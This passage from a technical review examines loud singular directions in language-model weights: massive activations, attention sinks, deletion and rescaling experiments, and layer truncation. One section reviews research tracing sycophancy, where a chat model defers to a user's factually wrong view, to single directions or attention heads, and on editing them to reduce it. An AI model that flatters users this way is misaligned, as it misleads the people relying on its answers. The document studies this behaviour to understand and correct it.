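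The huge values appear in one step, at the feed-forward layer of the second block. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, made a linear approximation of this layer and fed each of the approximation's input directions into the real layer. Only the top direction produced a huge output. For first tokens, the average length of the vector rose from 3.5 before the layer to 932 after it. They also linearised the whole block, and its top output direction lay within about 6 degrees of the direction that all the huge vectors share. These loud directions belong to linear approximations that combine several matrices, so they need not be the top directions of any one stored matrix.

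Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace the size of the jump to the product of the gate and up-projections. For the few entries that explode, the most important rows of these two matrices point in nearly the same direction, and the gate's nonlinear function has almost no effect. Entry k of the output is then roughly

λₖ(sᵀh)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a trigger direction that the exploding entries share, and λₖ is very large. Doubling a token's component along s quadruples the output. Most tokens have almost no component along s, but the first token does, because it can attend only to itself. The early attention layers therefore apply the same fixed matrix to it in every text, which turns it towards s. When placed first, 99.65% of the tokens in LLaMA-2-7B's vocabulary set off the explosion.

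Later blocks add little to these entries, so the values persist until a block near the end cancels them. Before each attention layer in between, normalisation rescales the vector of 4,096 entries to a length of 64 (ignoring the learned gains). In one LLaMA-2-7B hidden state, the four massive values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The first two have a ratio of 1.69 and the last two 1.68, so each pair presumably belongs to one token. After rescaling, both tokens have values of about 55 and 33 in these entries, and their ordinary entries shrink to nearly zero. The attention layer therefore receives nearly the same vector for both tokens, even if they represent different words.

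The key matrix maps a nearly constant vector to a nearly constant key. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other tokens, so the sink gets a high score across texts. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* locates sink signals at the quiet end of the unembedding matrix, where singular values are smallest, so projecting directions onto the vocabulary could easily miss this mechanism.

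In some models, these explosions depend on individual weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found abnormally large entries in the down-projections that produce them, which matches earlier work on "super weights", single weights whose removal cripples a model. But size alone doesn't identify a super weight. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that deleting the largest candidates did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it. The largest weight in that Qwen model was 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, where deletion did serious harm. The paper attributes the difference to each model family's activation outliers, which is consistent with the output-energy formula.

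### Models without massive activations

Recent work disagrees about whether massive activations cause sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that they do, because sinks appear in the layers after massive activations first appear, once the first token's vector has become nearly the same in every text. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) confirms that massive activations appear no later than sinks in three models (two layers earlier in GPT-2, one layer earlier in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama). But when the researchers held the massive entries at zero or at their median, the effect on attention depended on the architecture.

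Sun, Canziani and colleagues got the clearest evidence by changing the models' design before training. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are.

| Change to the design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
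| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by an entry-by-entry function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gate that depends on the input | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Sinks can form without massive activations, and a model can predict text just as well with very few of either. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another way to suppress massive activations while leaving sinks in place, by weakening the gradient through the value matrices. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* found that gating reduced both in Pythia-410M, with the peak activation falling from 643 to 157. As with Muon and Adam, prominent structure can reflect how a model was built and trained more than its ability.

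Massive activations also help explain why one direction can hold nearly all the activation variance, as in Pythia-1.4B. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that a sufficiently large activation makes one singular value dominate the matrix of a layer's activations. The proof doesn't imply that the weights have a loud direction.

### Indispensable but uninformative

A model that relies on massive activations doesn't work properly without them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity became infinite. Average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%, slightly below the 40% expected from guessing. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no damage. But when they set the massive activations to their average values, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and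 accuracy at 69%.

The model depends on those numbers, but they are practically the same for every text, so they can't carry information about a text's content. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann found a similar dependence one step earlier. When they removed each token's component along the trigger direction, the massive activations disappeared and the model produced random text.

Deleting a loud direction that supports an attention sink would damage arithmetic, translation and refusals together, and it could damage each of them more than deleting a matched control direction would. Only testing several unrelated behaviours would show that the damage is general. If a behaviour survives when the direction's contribution is replaced with its average instead of zero, the direction was mostly supplying a constant.

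Although the sink's key hardly changes, how well a query matches it varies from token to token, and this affects how much attention is left for other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks work as a kind of gate, because sinks nearly vanish when the model has an explicit gate that depends on the input, while a gate with fixed settings leaves the sink ratio at 41–44%. A loud query-key direction could therefore receive informative input on the query side even when its input on the key side is uninformative. In an induction head, for example, such a direction might help determine whether the head copies anything.

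### Circuit functions in single directions

Separating housekeeping from work on a particular task requires comparing inputs that differ only in what the task depends on. *Beyond Components* does this in GPT-2 small. Earlier work found that heads in different layers pass information through single directions of their value matrices, and the paper extends this idea to functions inside a head and to feed-forward layers.

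Ahmad, Joshi and Modi gave every singular direction a mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks with the weights fixed. The training rewarded masks that kept the model's predictions close to the original and penalised their total size. In the value-output products and feed-forward matrices, a mask of zero replaced the direction's signal with the one from a slightly altered prompt that had a different answer. In the query-key products, masking scaled the direction down.

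The three tasks were to supply the indirect object in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", to choose the pronoun that matches a name, and to give a year later than one in the prompt.

| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, masked model | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 79% | 70% | 77% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 77% | 75% | 86% |
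| Later year | 4.8% | – | – | 33% |

The pronoun result is strong. The result for years is hard to judge because many answers are correct and the paper gives no accuracy for this task. None of the rows shows that the kept directions are enough on their own, because many of the masked ones still carried signals from the altered prompt. If a direction contributes the same amount to both prompts, its mask can be set to zero without affecting the output, even if the model would fail without that direction. The method therefore filters out many such directions, which makes it good for finding task-specific signals but unsuitable for testing whether a direction is necessary.

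The top direction of head 7 in layer 11 barely distinguishes contexts that call for "he" from those that call for "she", even though its singular value is 22.07 and its word list begins with "herself", "Her" and "her". The average input along it was 0.755 in "he" contexts and 0.774 in "she" contexts. Multiplying by the singular value gives a contribution of about 17 in both cases, with a difference of only 0.4. Its mask for the pronoun task was 0.000013. The top direction of head 9 in layer 10 had a mask of 1. Its singular value is only 9.15, but its contribution differs by about 8.5 between the two contexts.

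So a top direction may or may not contribute to the task, and its word list isn't enough to tell. Looking at which tokens activate a direction can also mislead. In head 9.1, the 26th direction gave its highest score to the relevant year in 91% of the prompts, but its mask was close to zero. Other directions in the head picked out the same token, so this one may have been redundant.

In head 9.6, which helps with the indirect-object task, several functions seem to share one query-key product. The top direction, the first-token detector, had a mask of 0.53. The seventh, with a mask of 0.64, separated names from actions, scoring names at 3.5 on average and verbs such as "gave" at −4.4. The 28th, with a mask of 0.97, responded to names, especially at their first mention. Ahmad and colleagues also report, without giving a table, that their masks reproduced the model much better than keeping the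 loudest directions or a random selection. If the result holds up, it is direct evidence against using loudness to find task-specific content.

Ahmad and colleagues intervened on the pronoun task to test whether these directions cause the model's answers, since the masks alone don't prove it. They replaced the signal along each gender-related direction with its average for the opposite gender. At normal strength, this turned 83.5% of the "he" answers into "she", but only 4.7% of the "she" answers into "he". Reversing every answer took twice the normal strength in one case and five times in the other. They also added the changes directly to the final residual stream. These directions can therefore steer the output, but the amplified versions exaggerate how much they normally do so. All of this evidence comes from one small model and sentences with very regular forms, so we can infer little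 from it about how a large model stores a broader behaviour.

### Grouping heads by the shape of their spectrum

Analyzing every direction separately is slow for models with thousands of heads. An October 2025 study instead groups heads by the shape of their query-key spectrum, without running the model. It covers the Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 families, up to Llama 3.1 405B. The study divides the energies in each head's query-key product by their average and makes a histogram of the results. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the histograms into six groups. A gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, closely fits the average histogram of each group.

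The analysis used six groups to make the plots clearer, and a flexible curve fits many smooth shapes, so the good fit is weak evidence that there are six natural kinds of head. A more distinctive pattern is that the spectra in layers 33 to 48 of Llama 3.1 405B have much lighter tails than those in other layers, so extreme singular values are rarer there. The analysis suggests that these layers may be generalists, but it doesn't test whether heads in the same group have similar functions. Nobody has yet linked the shape of a head's spectrum to its function the way Bento linked distance dependence to induction.

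## What happens when loud directions are deleted or rescaled

When deleting the loud band makes a behaviour collapse, researchers usually conclude that the band carried the behaviour. This conclusion requires that the deletion harms the behaviour, that an equally large edit elsewhere harms it less, and that the harm comes from losing something the model learned to compute rather than from general disruption.

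Dewage and colleagues matched their control deletions to the loud band only in the number of directions removed, so the controls are a weak test of the second premise. Even perfectly matched controls would not establish the last premise, as the example of attention sinks shows.

### Deleting the top 1% of query and key directions

Shihab and colleagues deleted directions under much stricter controls. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-3-Mini, the only one of the four with instruction tuning. In each model they picked nine to twelve consecutive layers near the middle, 39 in all, whose weights had a heavy fitted tail (an exponent below 2.5) and an unusually large energy gap between the loudest and quietest directions. They chose the layers before running any tests, so they could not favour those where deletion did damage. The results don't cover layers with flatter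 spectra.

They set the top 1% of singular values to zero in the query and key matrices of every attention head in those layers, rounding up, so a matrix with 128 active directions lost two. They then ran five benchmarks: GSM8K (school-level maths word problems), ARC-Challenge (school science questions), DROP (questions about a passage that often require counting or arithmetic), BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of difficult reasoning puzzles) and MMLU with written-out reasoning. The table gives the average score across the five for Llama-3.1-8B.

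| Edit | Average score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | – |
| Delete the top 1% | 35.1 | 22.8 |
| Subtract a random matrix with the same singular values as the deleted part | 54.8 | 3.1 |
| Add noise outside the loud band, matched on activation scale | 54.4 | 3.5 |
| Delete the lowest 1% | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Delete the top 1% and put equally strong random directions in its place | 50.9 | 7.0 |

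Deleting the loud directions did more harm than the random matrices did in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median gap of 22.7 points. The gap stayed significant in 18 of them after a correction for multiple tests. The confidence intervals account for variation from the choice of test questions but not from the choice of random directions, of which there were only five sets.

The two inconclusive cases are Mistral on MMLU, with a gap of 4.2 points, and Phi on ARC-Challenge, with a gap of 3.5. Mistral's gap on ARC-Challenge is 24.4 points, and Phi's on MMLU is 29.3. This reversal is strange because both benchmarks consist of multiple-choice exam questions. If the loud band served one function that all such questions require, the models should not differ this much in which benchmark has the larger gap.

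The harm also grew steadily with the size of the edit, without the sudden drop expected if the model broke past some threshold. Multiplying the top singular values by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 57.8 to 53.9, 46.8, 38.6 and 32.7, respectively.

The edited models kept between 42% and 89% of their original scores. Some of that was guesswork, since Phi's final MMLU score of 25.0 is chance level. But Llama still solved about a third of the GSM8K problems, so the deleted directions contribute heavily to the behaviour without being strictly necessary for it. The experiment doesn't show whether the loud band is sufficient, because no model was run on that band alone.

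### What the controls leave open

The random-matrix control matches the deletion in rank, energy and largest stretch, but deletion removes energy from the weights, while subtracting the control adds it. This is because a random matrix is almost perpendicular to the learned weights, so subtracting it also leaves every learned direction nearly intact. In the edited Llama layers, the top 1% of directions holds 37.6% of the energy. Deleting them leaves the matrices with 62% of their original energy, while the control raises them to about 138%. The comparison therefore shows that Llama tolerates a large amount of added noise much better than the loss of its loudest directions, but not what would happen if the same energy were removed from elsewhere in the weights.

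Removing that much energy elsewhere would require deleting a great many directions, enough to hold 60% of the energy below the top 1%. Shihab and colleagues came closest when they deleted the bottom half of the spectrum, which left Llama's GSM8K score at 57.9. That half holds only about 6% of the energy, judging by how much they had to rescale the matrices to restore their size.

The activation-matched noise has a similar limitation. Deleting singular directions can only shrink a matrix's own output, whereas independent noise enlarges it on average, so the two outputs can match in size to within about 2% only if both changes are small. Either the match applies to activations further downstream, or the noise was a fairly mild edit.

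They also tested whether the lost energy alone explains the damage. After the deletion, they scaled up all the remaining directions until the matrix had its original total energy. GSM8K accuracy was 31.9, slightly below the 32.7 without rescaling, so restoring the energy did not repair the damage.

The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. In that edit, Shihab and colleagues delete the loud directions and then add random ones with the same singular values. This removes the same learned directions as plain deletion and also adds noise, so it should do at least as much damage. Instead the loss is 7.0 points, compared with 22.8 for plain deletion, so adding random directions reversed about 70% of the harm. Shihab and colleagues cite this edit as evidence that the learned orientation matters, because it hurts more than the random-matrix control. The comparison with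 plain deletion is more informative, and it suggests otherwise. If the 7.0 figure is right, most of the damage from plain deletion came from losing strong directions of any kind, not the particular ones that training produced. The figure could also be an error, since nothing else in their results suggests that random directions can replace learned ones. Somebody should repeat this edit before anyone relies on either reading.

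There are other signs that the figures need replication. Two tables report the same query-key deletion in Llama. They agree on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, but one gives losses of 26.9 points on MMLU and 20.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, while the other gives 13.8 and 15.2. When the researchers edited one Llama layer at a time, editing any of the five even-numbered layers lowered the GSM8K score more (8.3 to 21.2 points) than editing any of the four odd-numbered ones (4.9 to 7.6). Llama's layers all have the same design, so there is no obvious reason for the losses to alternate. The main result is still large and in the same direction in every model, but the exact sizes are less reliable than the reported decimal places suggest.

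### Which abilities suffer

The component results help evaluate the last premise because they compare different parts of the same layers and include ordinary text prediction. The benchmark columns show how many points Llama-3.1-8B lost after the top 1% of directions were deleted.

| Matrices edited | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | DROP | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | Rise in WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
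| Query and key | 25.1 | 18.6 | 24.1 | 15.2 | 13.8 | 0.10 |
| Value and attention-output | 14.7 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 0.08 |
| Feed-forward | 17.2 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 15.6 | 0.14 |
| All attention | 29.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 18.9 | 17.1 | 0.16 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 32.4 | 26.0 | 28.7 | 24.9 | 25.1 | 0.22 |
| Matched random edits | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

Query and key directions matter most for GSM8K and DROP, while feed-forward directions matter most for BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU. The edits removed different amounts of energy from each kind of matrix, so comparing the rows doesn't rank the components fairly. The results do show that the loud band affects more than attention scores.

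Perplexity hardly changed, which is good evidence against general disruption. It is also evidence against the idea that these directions mainly support attention sinks, since removing massive activations ruins ordinary text prediction. Random edits raised perplexity half as much as the query-key deletion did but lowered the GSM8K score only a tenth as much. This difference between the effects on perplexity and GSM8K may depend on how much one deletes, because Staats and colleagues found that removing the loudest tenth of directions severely worsened perplexity.

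Still, a model can lose a real ability with only a small change in perplexity. Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens in an encyclopaedia article don't require the model to look up an earlier number. A GSM8K answer is correct only if every step is. If a problem has five independent steps, a score of 57.8% requires about 90% success per step, and a score of 32.7% requires about 80%. A moderate rise in the error rate at a few important tokens would be enough to produce the whole drop.

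Three other tests help show which abilities the query-key deletion affects. Accuracy on a long-context coreference test (working out which person or thing a later mention refers to) fell from 73.6 to 61.8 after the deletion. IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit, fell from 71.4 to 67.9. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a missing word in a short sentence refers to, fell from 76.8 to 74.9.

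Shihab and colleagues treat the coreference result as evidence that the damage extends beyond mathematics to any task that involves tracking variables. However, they made that test by swapping names and numbers in GSM8K problems, so it is less independent of the maths benchmark than it sounds. WinoGrande also tests coreference, but scores on it fell by less than two points, perhaps because its sentences are short and the model doesn't have to look far back. Shihab and colleagues don't report scores after random edits for these three tests, so it isn't clear how much of each drop a random edit would also have caused.

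Instruction tuning doesn't remove the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the deletion lowered the GSM8K score from 79.1 to 55.6, while random edits lowered it to 77.8. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the deletion lowered the score from 91.8 to 70.9, while random edits lowered it to 90.6.

### Lost values and misplaced attention

The researchers ran 400 examples before and after the deletion, which showed the damage in more detail. The share of attention on relevant tokens (the entities in the question and earlier intermediate results) fell by 18 percentage points. Attention in the selected heads also became more spread out, with entropy rising by 42%. Annotators sorted the mistakes by type without knowing which model had produced each answer.

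| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value assigned to the wrong person or quantity | 12% | 33% |
| Correct intermediate result later lost or replaced | 15% | 21% |
| Arithmetic mistake | 20% | 24% |
| Invented condition | 8% | 9% |
| Formatting problem | 5% | 5% |
| No error | 40% | 8% |

After the edit, misassigned values rose from a fifth of all errors to more than a third, while arithmetic mistakes fell from a third to about a quarter. If the edit had made the model worse at everything, these shares should have stayed roughly the same. The shift fits the view that loud query-key directions help a head find the right earlier token, and it is the study's best evidence that the model lost a computation. But the researchers don't give the same breakdown for the random edits, so they can't rule out that any damage to attention would cause the same mistakes.

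They also fitted a regression that predicts errors from the edit. Adding attention entropy and the attention on relevant tokens as predictors reduced the direct effect of the edit by 46%. They describe this as a consistency check, not proof of the causal path, because the deletion changes attention and accuracy together and a third factor could drive both.

If the query-key product is what matters, an edit that hits the product's loud directions more accurately should do more damage. Deleting directions from the query and key matrices separately puts only about half of the resulting change in the product within its loud directions. An edit optimised for the product at each distance raises that share to between 72% and 79%, and it lowered average scores by a further 2.6 to 3.2 points. The optimised edit therefore did more damage, as predicted, but the difference was small. Shihab and colleagues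 separately estimate that damage rises by 6.8 points for every 10 percentage points added to this share, which would predict a further loss of almost 20 points, so their estimate clearly doesn't describe the difference between these two edits.

### What the participation-ratio bound proves

The study also offers a mathematical reason why a concentrated spectrum might produce selective attention. At a fixed distance between two tokens, the attention score is a sum with one term per singular direction:

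z = σ₁q₁ + σ₂q₂ + …

Each q is the product of the first token's component along one side of the direction and the second token's component along the other side. This product is usually small but occasionally very large. When many independent terms of similar size add up, the extremes average out and the sum approaches a bell curve, but when a few terms dominate, the sum is still occasionally extreme.

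Kurtosis measures how heavy the extremes are. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and equals 3 for a bell curve. The theorem is

kurtosis of z ≥ 3 + (1 − η)c / (Λ²r)

where r is the participation ratio of the query-key product. The number c measures how heavy-tailed the individual terms are, with the loudest counting most, and must be positive. Λ is an upper limit on the variance of any combination of the terms, and η, which must be below 1, allows for interactions between terms that cancel some of the extremes.

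The median values for Llama are c = 3.4, Λ = 1.36, η = 0.44 and r = 6.2, which give a lower bound of 3.17 on the kurtosis. With a participation ratio of 100 and everything else unchanged, the bound would be 3.01. Concentration therefore guarantees a heavier tail than a bell curve's, but only slightly. The measured kurtosis was much higher than the bound, and more concentrated products tended to have higher kurtosis, with median rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.80 in the four models. Deleting the loud directions reduced the kurtosis by 31%.

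The conditions held in 28 of the 39 layers. Even there, the theorem only describes how extreme the scores are. It doesn't establish that the highest score goes to the right token, or that the model's answer depends on that score. Attention sinks also produce extreme scores, so a heavy tail could simply reflect a sink. The bound works in only one direction, since scores could be heavy-tailed for other reasons even when the spectrum is flat. It also doesn't apply to value, output or feed-forward matrices.

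Shuffling which singular value goes with which direction damaged several abilities, even though it left the participation ratio, a measure of concentration, unchanged. A model's abilities therefore depend on which directions have the large singular values, and a number computed from the singular values alone can't identify those directions.

### Concentration during training and in adapters

Shihab and colleagues tracked the same measure of weight concentration, the inverse participation ratio, while small transformers learned modular addition, subtraction and division. Across 12 runs, the ratio completed 80% of its eventual change a median of 360 updates before validation accuracy did. The median lead was 290 updates for the fitted power-law exponent and 210 for attention entropy.

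This would be hard to use as a warning, because one can't tell when a quantity is 80% of the way to its final value without knowing that value. Something else in training could also cause both changes. The result agrees with Xu's observation that a loud query or key direction emerged shortly before similar models generalised, but neither experiment removes the direction during training to see whether the model still learns.

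They also tried using the loud band to speed up fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small addition to each, here with 16 directions. Standard LoRA starts this addition at zero. An existing variant, PiSSA, starts it from the matrix's top singular directions and subtracts them from the frozen part, so the model is unchanged at first. The new version does the same but raises the singular values to the power 1.5 and rescales them to keep the total energy, which gives the loudest directions more weight. For example, singular values of 4 and 1 would become about 4.09 and 0.51.

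| Benchmark | Updates to reach the target, LoRA | PiSSA | Extra weight on the loudest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 920 | 680 | 540 |
| ARC-Challenge | 840 | 700 | 610 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 960 | 790 | 720 |
| DROP | over 1,000 | 930 | 860 |

The final scores differed from PiSSA's by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, which could be chance. Raising the power to 2 erased most of the gain, with 640 updates on GSM8K. Loud directions are apparently a good place to start training, but this is weak evidence about what they encode. In these methods, the starting size of one half of the addition sets how fast the other half learns, so the new version effectively takes larger steps along the loudest directions. All methods used the same learning rate, and a better-tuned rate might have closed the gap. The researchers define a control that would test this by starting from random directions with the same energy,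 but they don't report its scores.

### Sharpening and flattening feed-forward spectra

Deletion is a drastic edit. Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, make gentler changes to the up- and down-projections in every layer of five instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. They keep all the singular directions and replace each singular value with

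σᵢ′ = G(σᵢ/G)^(1+α)

where G is the geometric mean of the matrix's singular values. A positive α sharpens the spectrum by moving every value further from G, and a negative α flattens it. The small matrix used earlier has singular values of 6.71 and 2.24, and its G is 3.87. Flattening it with α = −0.2 gives 6.01 and 2.50, and sharpening it with α = 0.2 gives 7.49 and 2.00. The top direction's energy share changes from 90% to 85% or 93%.

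The formula preserves the geometric mean but not the total energy, which in this example changes from 50 to 42 or 60. It also strengthens the quiet end whenever it weakens the loud band. So a change in behaviour could come from the loud band, the quiet end or the overall size of the matrix. The edit is stronger in some layers than in others. Based on the reported figures, the top singular value in the up-projection of Llama-3.1-8B's last block is about 12 times the geometric mean, so α = −0.15 would cut it by roughly 31%.

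Flattening with α = −0.15 raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.324 to 0.551 when the model was instructed to answer directly and show no reasoning. The table also lists the model's scores on other tests, including BFCL, which measures whether a model can call software functions correctly.

| Test | Flattened (α = −0.15) | Original | Sharpened (α = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct answer | 0.551 | 0.324 | 0.250 |
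| GSM8K, with reasoning | 0.752 | 0.807 | 0.757 |
| MATH, direct answer | 0.222 | 0.212 | 0.216 |
| MATH, with reasoning | 0.354 | 0.504 | 0.384 |
| ARC-Challenge, direct answer | 0.789 | 0.815 | 0.779 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.321 | 0.447 | 0.364 |
| BFCL | 0.383 | 0.593 | 0.177 |

When the model could write out its reasoning, flattening lowered its score on GSM8K by 5.5 points and on MATH, a set of harder problems, by 15. Its scores on function calling and MMLU-Pro also fell sharply.

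Luan and colleagues checked whether the gain came from better formatting and found no format errors before or after the edit. But their scorer would rarely record a format error, because it takes the last number in the text when it finds no boxed answer, and almost any reply to a maths problem contains a number.

The flattened model may also have stopped following the instruction to skip the reasoning. Replies could run to 256 tokens, which leaves room for several worked steps. If the flattened model scored 0.752 when it wrote out its steps, as it does when asked to, and 0.324 when it didn't, then writing them out in only about half of its replies would produce the whole gain. Reply lengths would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report them for this test.

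Some of the other large gains also look like changes in answering style. On a BIG-Bench Hard task about sequences of events, flattening raised Qwen3-8B from 0.080 to 0.580 and Qwen3-30B-A3B from 0.024 to 0.524. The task has four options, so guessing should score about 0.25. Scores far below that usually mean the scorer can't find a valid answer in the model's output. The models probably already had the ability, and the edit changed how they expressed it.

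The researchers chose the best of nine α values for each result using the test questions themselves. This makes small improvements unreliable, because the best of nine noisy scores will often beat the original by luck. Luck can't account for the GSM8K gain of 22.7 points on 1,319 questions, especially as the milder settings of −0.1 and −0.05 also helped, with scores of 0.506 and 0.416. But the effect is fragile, and at α = −0.2 the score fell to 0.248, below the original model's. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on the same test rose from 0.864 to 0.898 after sharpening.

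The best setting rarely raised a model's average score on a whole benchmark suite by much. The researchers tested each of the five models on four suites. Only two averages rose by more than 3 points, both for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which gained 5.1 and 6.7 points.

These experiments never remove or isolate a direction, so they don't establish that any direction is necessary or sufficient. They also have no random-direction control, so they provide little evidence about specificity. They do show that a moderate change in the balance between loud and quiet directions affects some tests far more than others, and that opposite changes can harm the same test. The original spectrum is close to the best one for most tests in the table. This is evidence against the view that the loud band's energy is mostly incidental, though the damage from flattening could come from strengthening the quiet directions instead.

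### Sycophancy and a single direction

Benchmarks like GSM8K combine many abilities, so a narrower behaviour is a better test of what a loud direction does. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël studies sycophancy, a chat model's tendency to defer to a user's opinion even when that opinion is factually wrong. In ten of eleven open models (1 to 14 billion weights), Noël traces the behaviour to the dominant singular directions of one feed-forward matrix in one layer. Noël finds that layer from the weights alone, by comparing how far the dominant direction stands out from the rest in each layer.

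Compressing the dominant direction steadily lowered the rate at which the models sided with the user in a forced choice. A companion paper, *Belief Without Justification* (Noël), reports a reduction of 31 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. Amplifying the direction raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts.

This two-way response is better evidence than a deletion, because general damage can make a behaviour disappear but is less likely to increase it when the same direction is turned up. The effect could still be broader than sycophancy. A direction might control how much weight a model gives to the prompt compared with what it learned in training, in which case turning it down would also make the model ignore users who are right.

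A forced choice between agreeing and disagreeing can't separate these cases unless the test includes true statements by the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement as separate behaviours, and a fall in the rate of agreement on this test could involve more than one of them. An edit that removes only sycophancy should leave genuine agreement unchanged.

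Noël found that strong compression affected the models' other capabilities, which suggests that the loudest direction in a layer serves many purposes, including deference. Noël proposes keeping the size of the edit far below 1 divided by the layer's signal-to-noise ratio. Under this limit, the more a direction stands out, the less one can safely change it. The trade-off isn't universal, since in Gemma-4-E2B-it the edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning at the same time.

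Choosing a layer by its dominant direction also carries a risk, because massive activations often start in a feed-forward layer near the beginning of a model. In Qwen3-8B, measurements by Luan and colleagues imply that the top singular value of the second block's down-projection is about 19 times the geometric mean. If the method selected such a layer, compressing its top direction might weaken attention sinks and change many behaviours at once. Comparing the edit with an equal compression of the second or third direction in the same matrix, on sycophancy and several unrelated tasks, would address both concerns.

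Other researchers place sycophancy in the attention heads. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect it throughout the network, then used them to steer the models. Steering worked best in a few heads in the middle layers, although the classifiers also detected sycophancy in the feed-forward layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that switching off a set of heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The stable accuracy indicates that the heads affect deference and not knowledge, which a forced-choice rate alone can't show.

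These findings are compatible with Noël's, because a behaviour can depend on a chain of components, and editing any of them may change it. But the findings do mean that a successful edit to one direction doesn't show that the behaviour resides only there, or that this direction is the best place to change it.

The exception among Noël's eleven models is Mistral-7B-v0.3, where sycophancy appeared to be spread across the spectrum and the edit failed. Noël reports that this could be predicted in advance from the shape of the model's spectrum. Shihab and colleagues edited the base version of the same model, and deleting its loudest query and key directions lowered its scores by 26 to 28 points on four of the five benchmarks. The comparison is inexact because the two studies edited different matrices and Noël used the instruction-tuned version. But it suggests that a model can rely heavily on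 its loud directions for one behaviour and hardly at all for another.

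## What the rest of the spectrum holds

A model may need its loud band but be unable to work with that band alone. Compression research suggests that the loud band isn't enough for text prediction across a whole model, since plain truncation left LLaMA-7B little better than guessing. But researchers have deleted almost everything below the loud band in single layers and seen accuracy rise.

### Better answers from a truncated layer

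Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, call this edit LASER, short for layer-selective rank reduction. It keeps only the top singular directions of one weight matrix and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, without retraining. For each model and task, they tried many combinations of matrix and number of directions on a fifth of the questions, then scored the most accurate one on the other four-fifths. Some of the best edits removed about 99% of the directions. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, that leaves about 41 of 4,096.

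The table lists the largest gains and two cases with little or no gain. Loss is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer.

| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Gender of a person in a biography | 70.9 | 97.5 | 3.86 | 4.20 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Epistemic reasoning | 44.8 | 63.4 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| GPT-J | Wikidata questions | 51.8 | 65.9 | 3.52 | 2.86 |
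| LLaMA-2-7B | Gender of a person in a biography | 75.5 | 88.4 | 3.48 | 2.93 |
| GPT-J | CounterFact (simple facts) | 13.1 | 24.0 | 5.78 | 5.05 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | CounterFact | 35.6 | 37.6 | 3.61 | 3.49 |
| GPT-J | HotPotQA (multi-step questions) | 19.6 | 19.5 | 3.40 | 3.39 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and test, and by more than five points in 11 of them. The final scores come from questions not used in the search, so luck can't explain the largest gains.

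The benefit depended heavily on the layer. In GPT-J, truncating attention matrices made little difference on CounterFact. Truncating feed-forward matrices hurt performance in the early layers and started to help around layer 20. *Characterizing the Accuracy -- Efficiency Trade-off of Low-rank Decomposition in Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-7B, where decomposing either of the first two layers reduced accuracy far more than decomposing one of the last three, which reduced it by about 3% on average.

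GPT-J mostly recovered facts that appear rarely in its training data. Ordinary text prediction became slightly worse, with perplexity on the training corpus rising from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, depending on the matrix.

### Explanations for the gains

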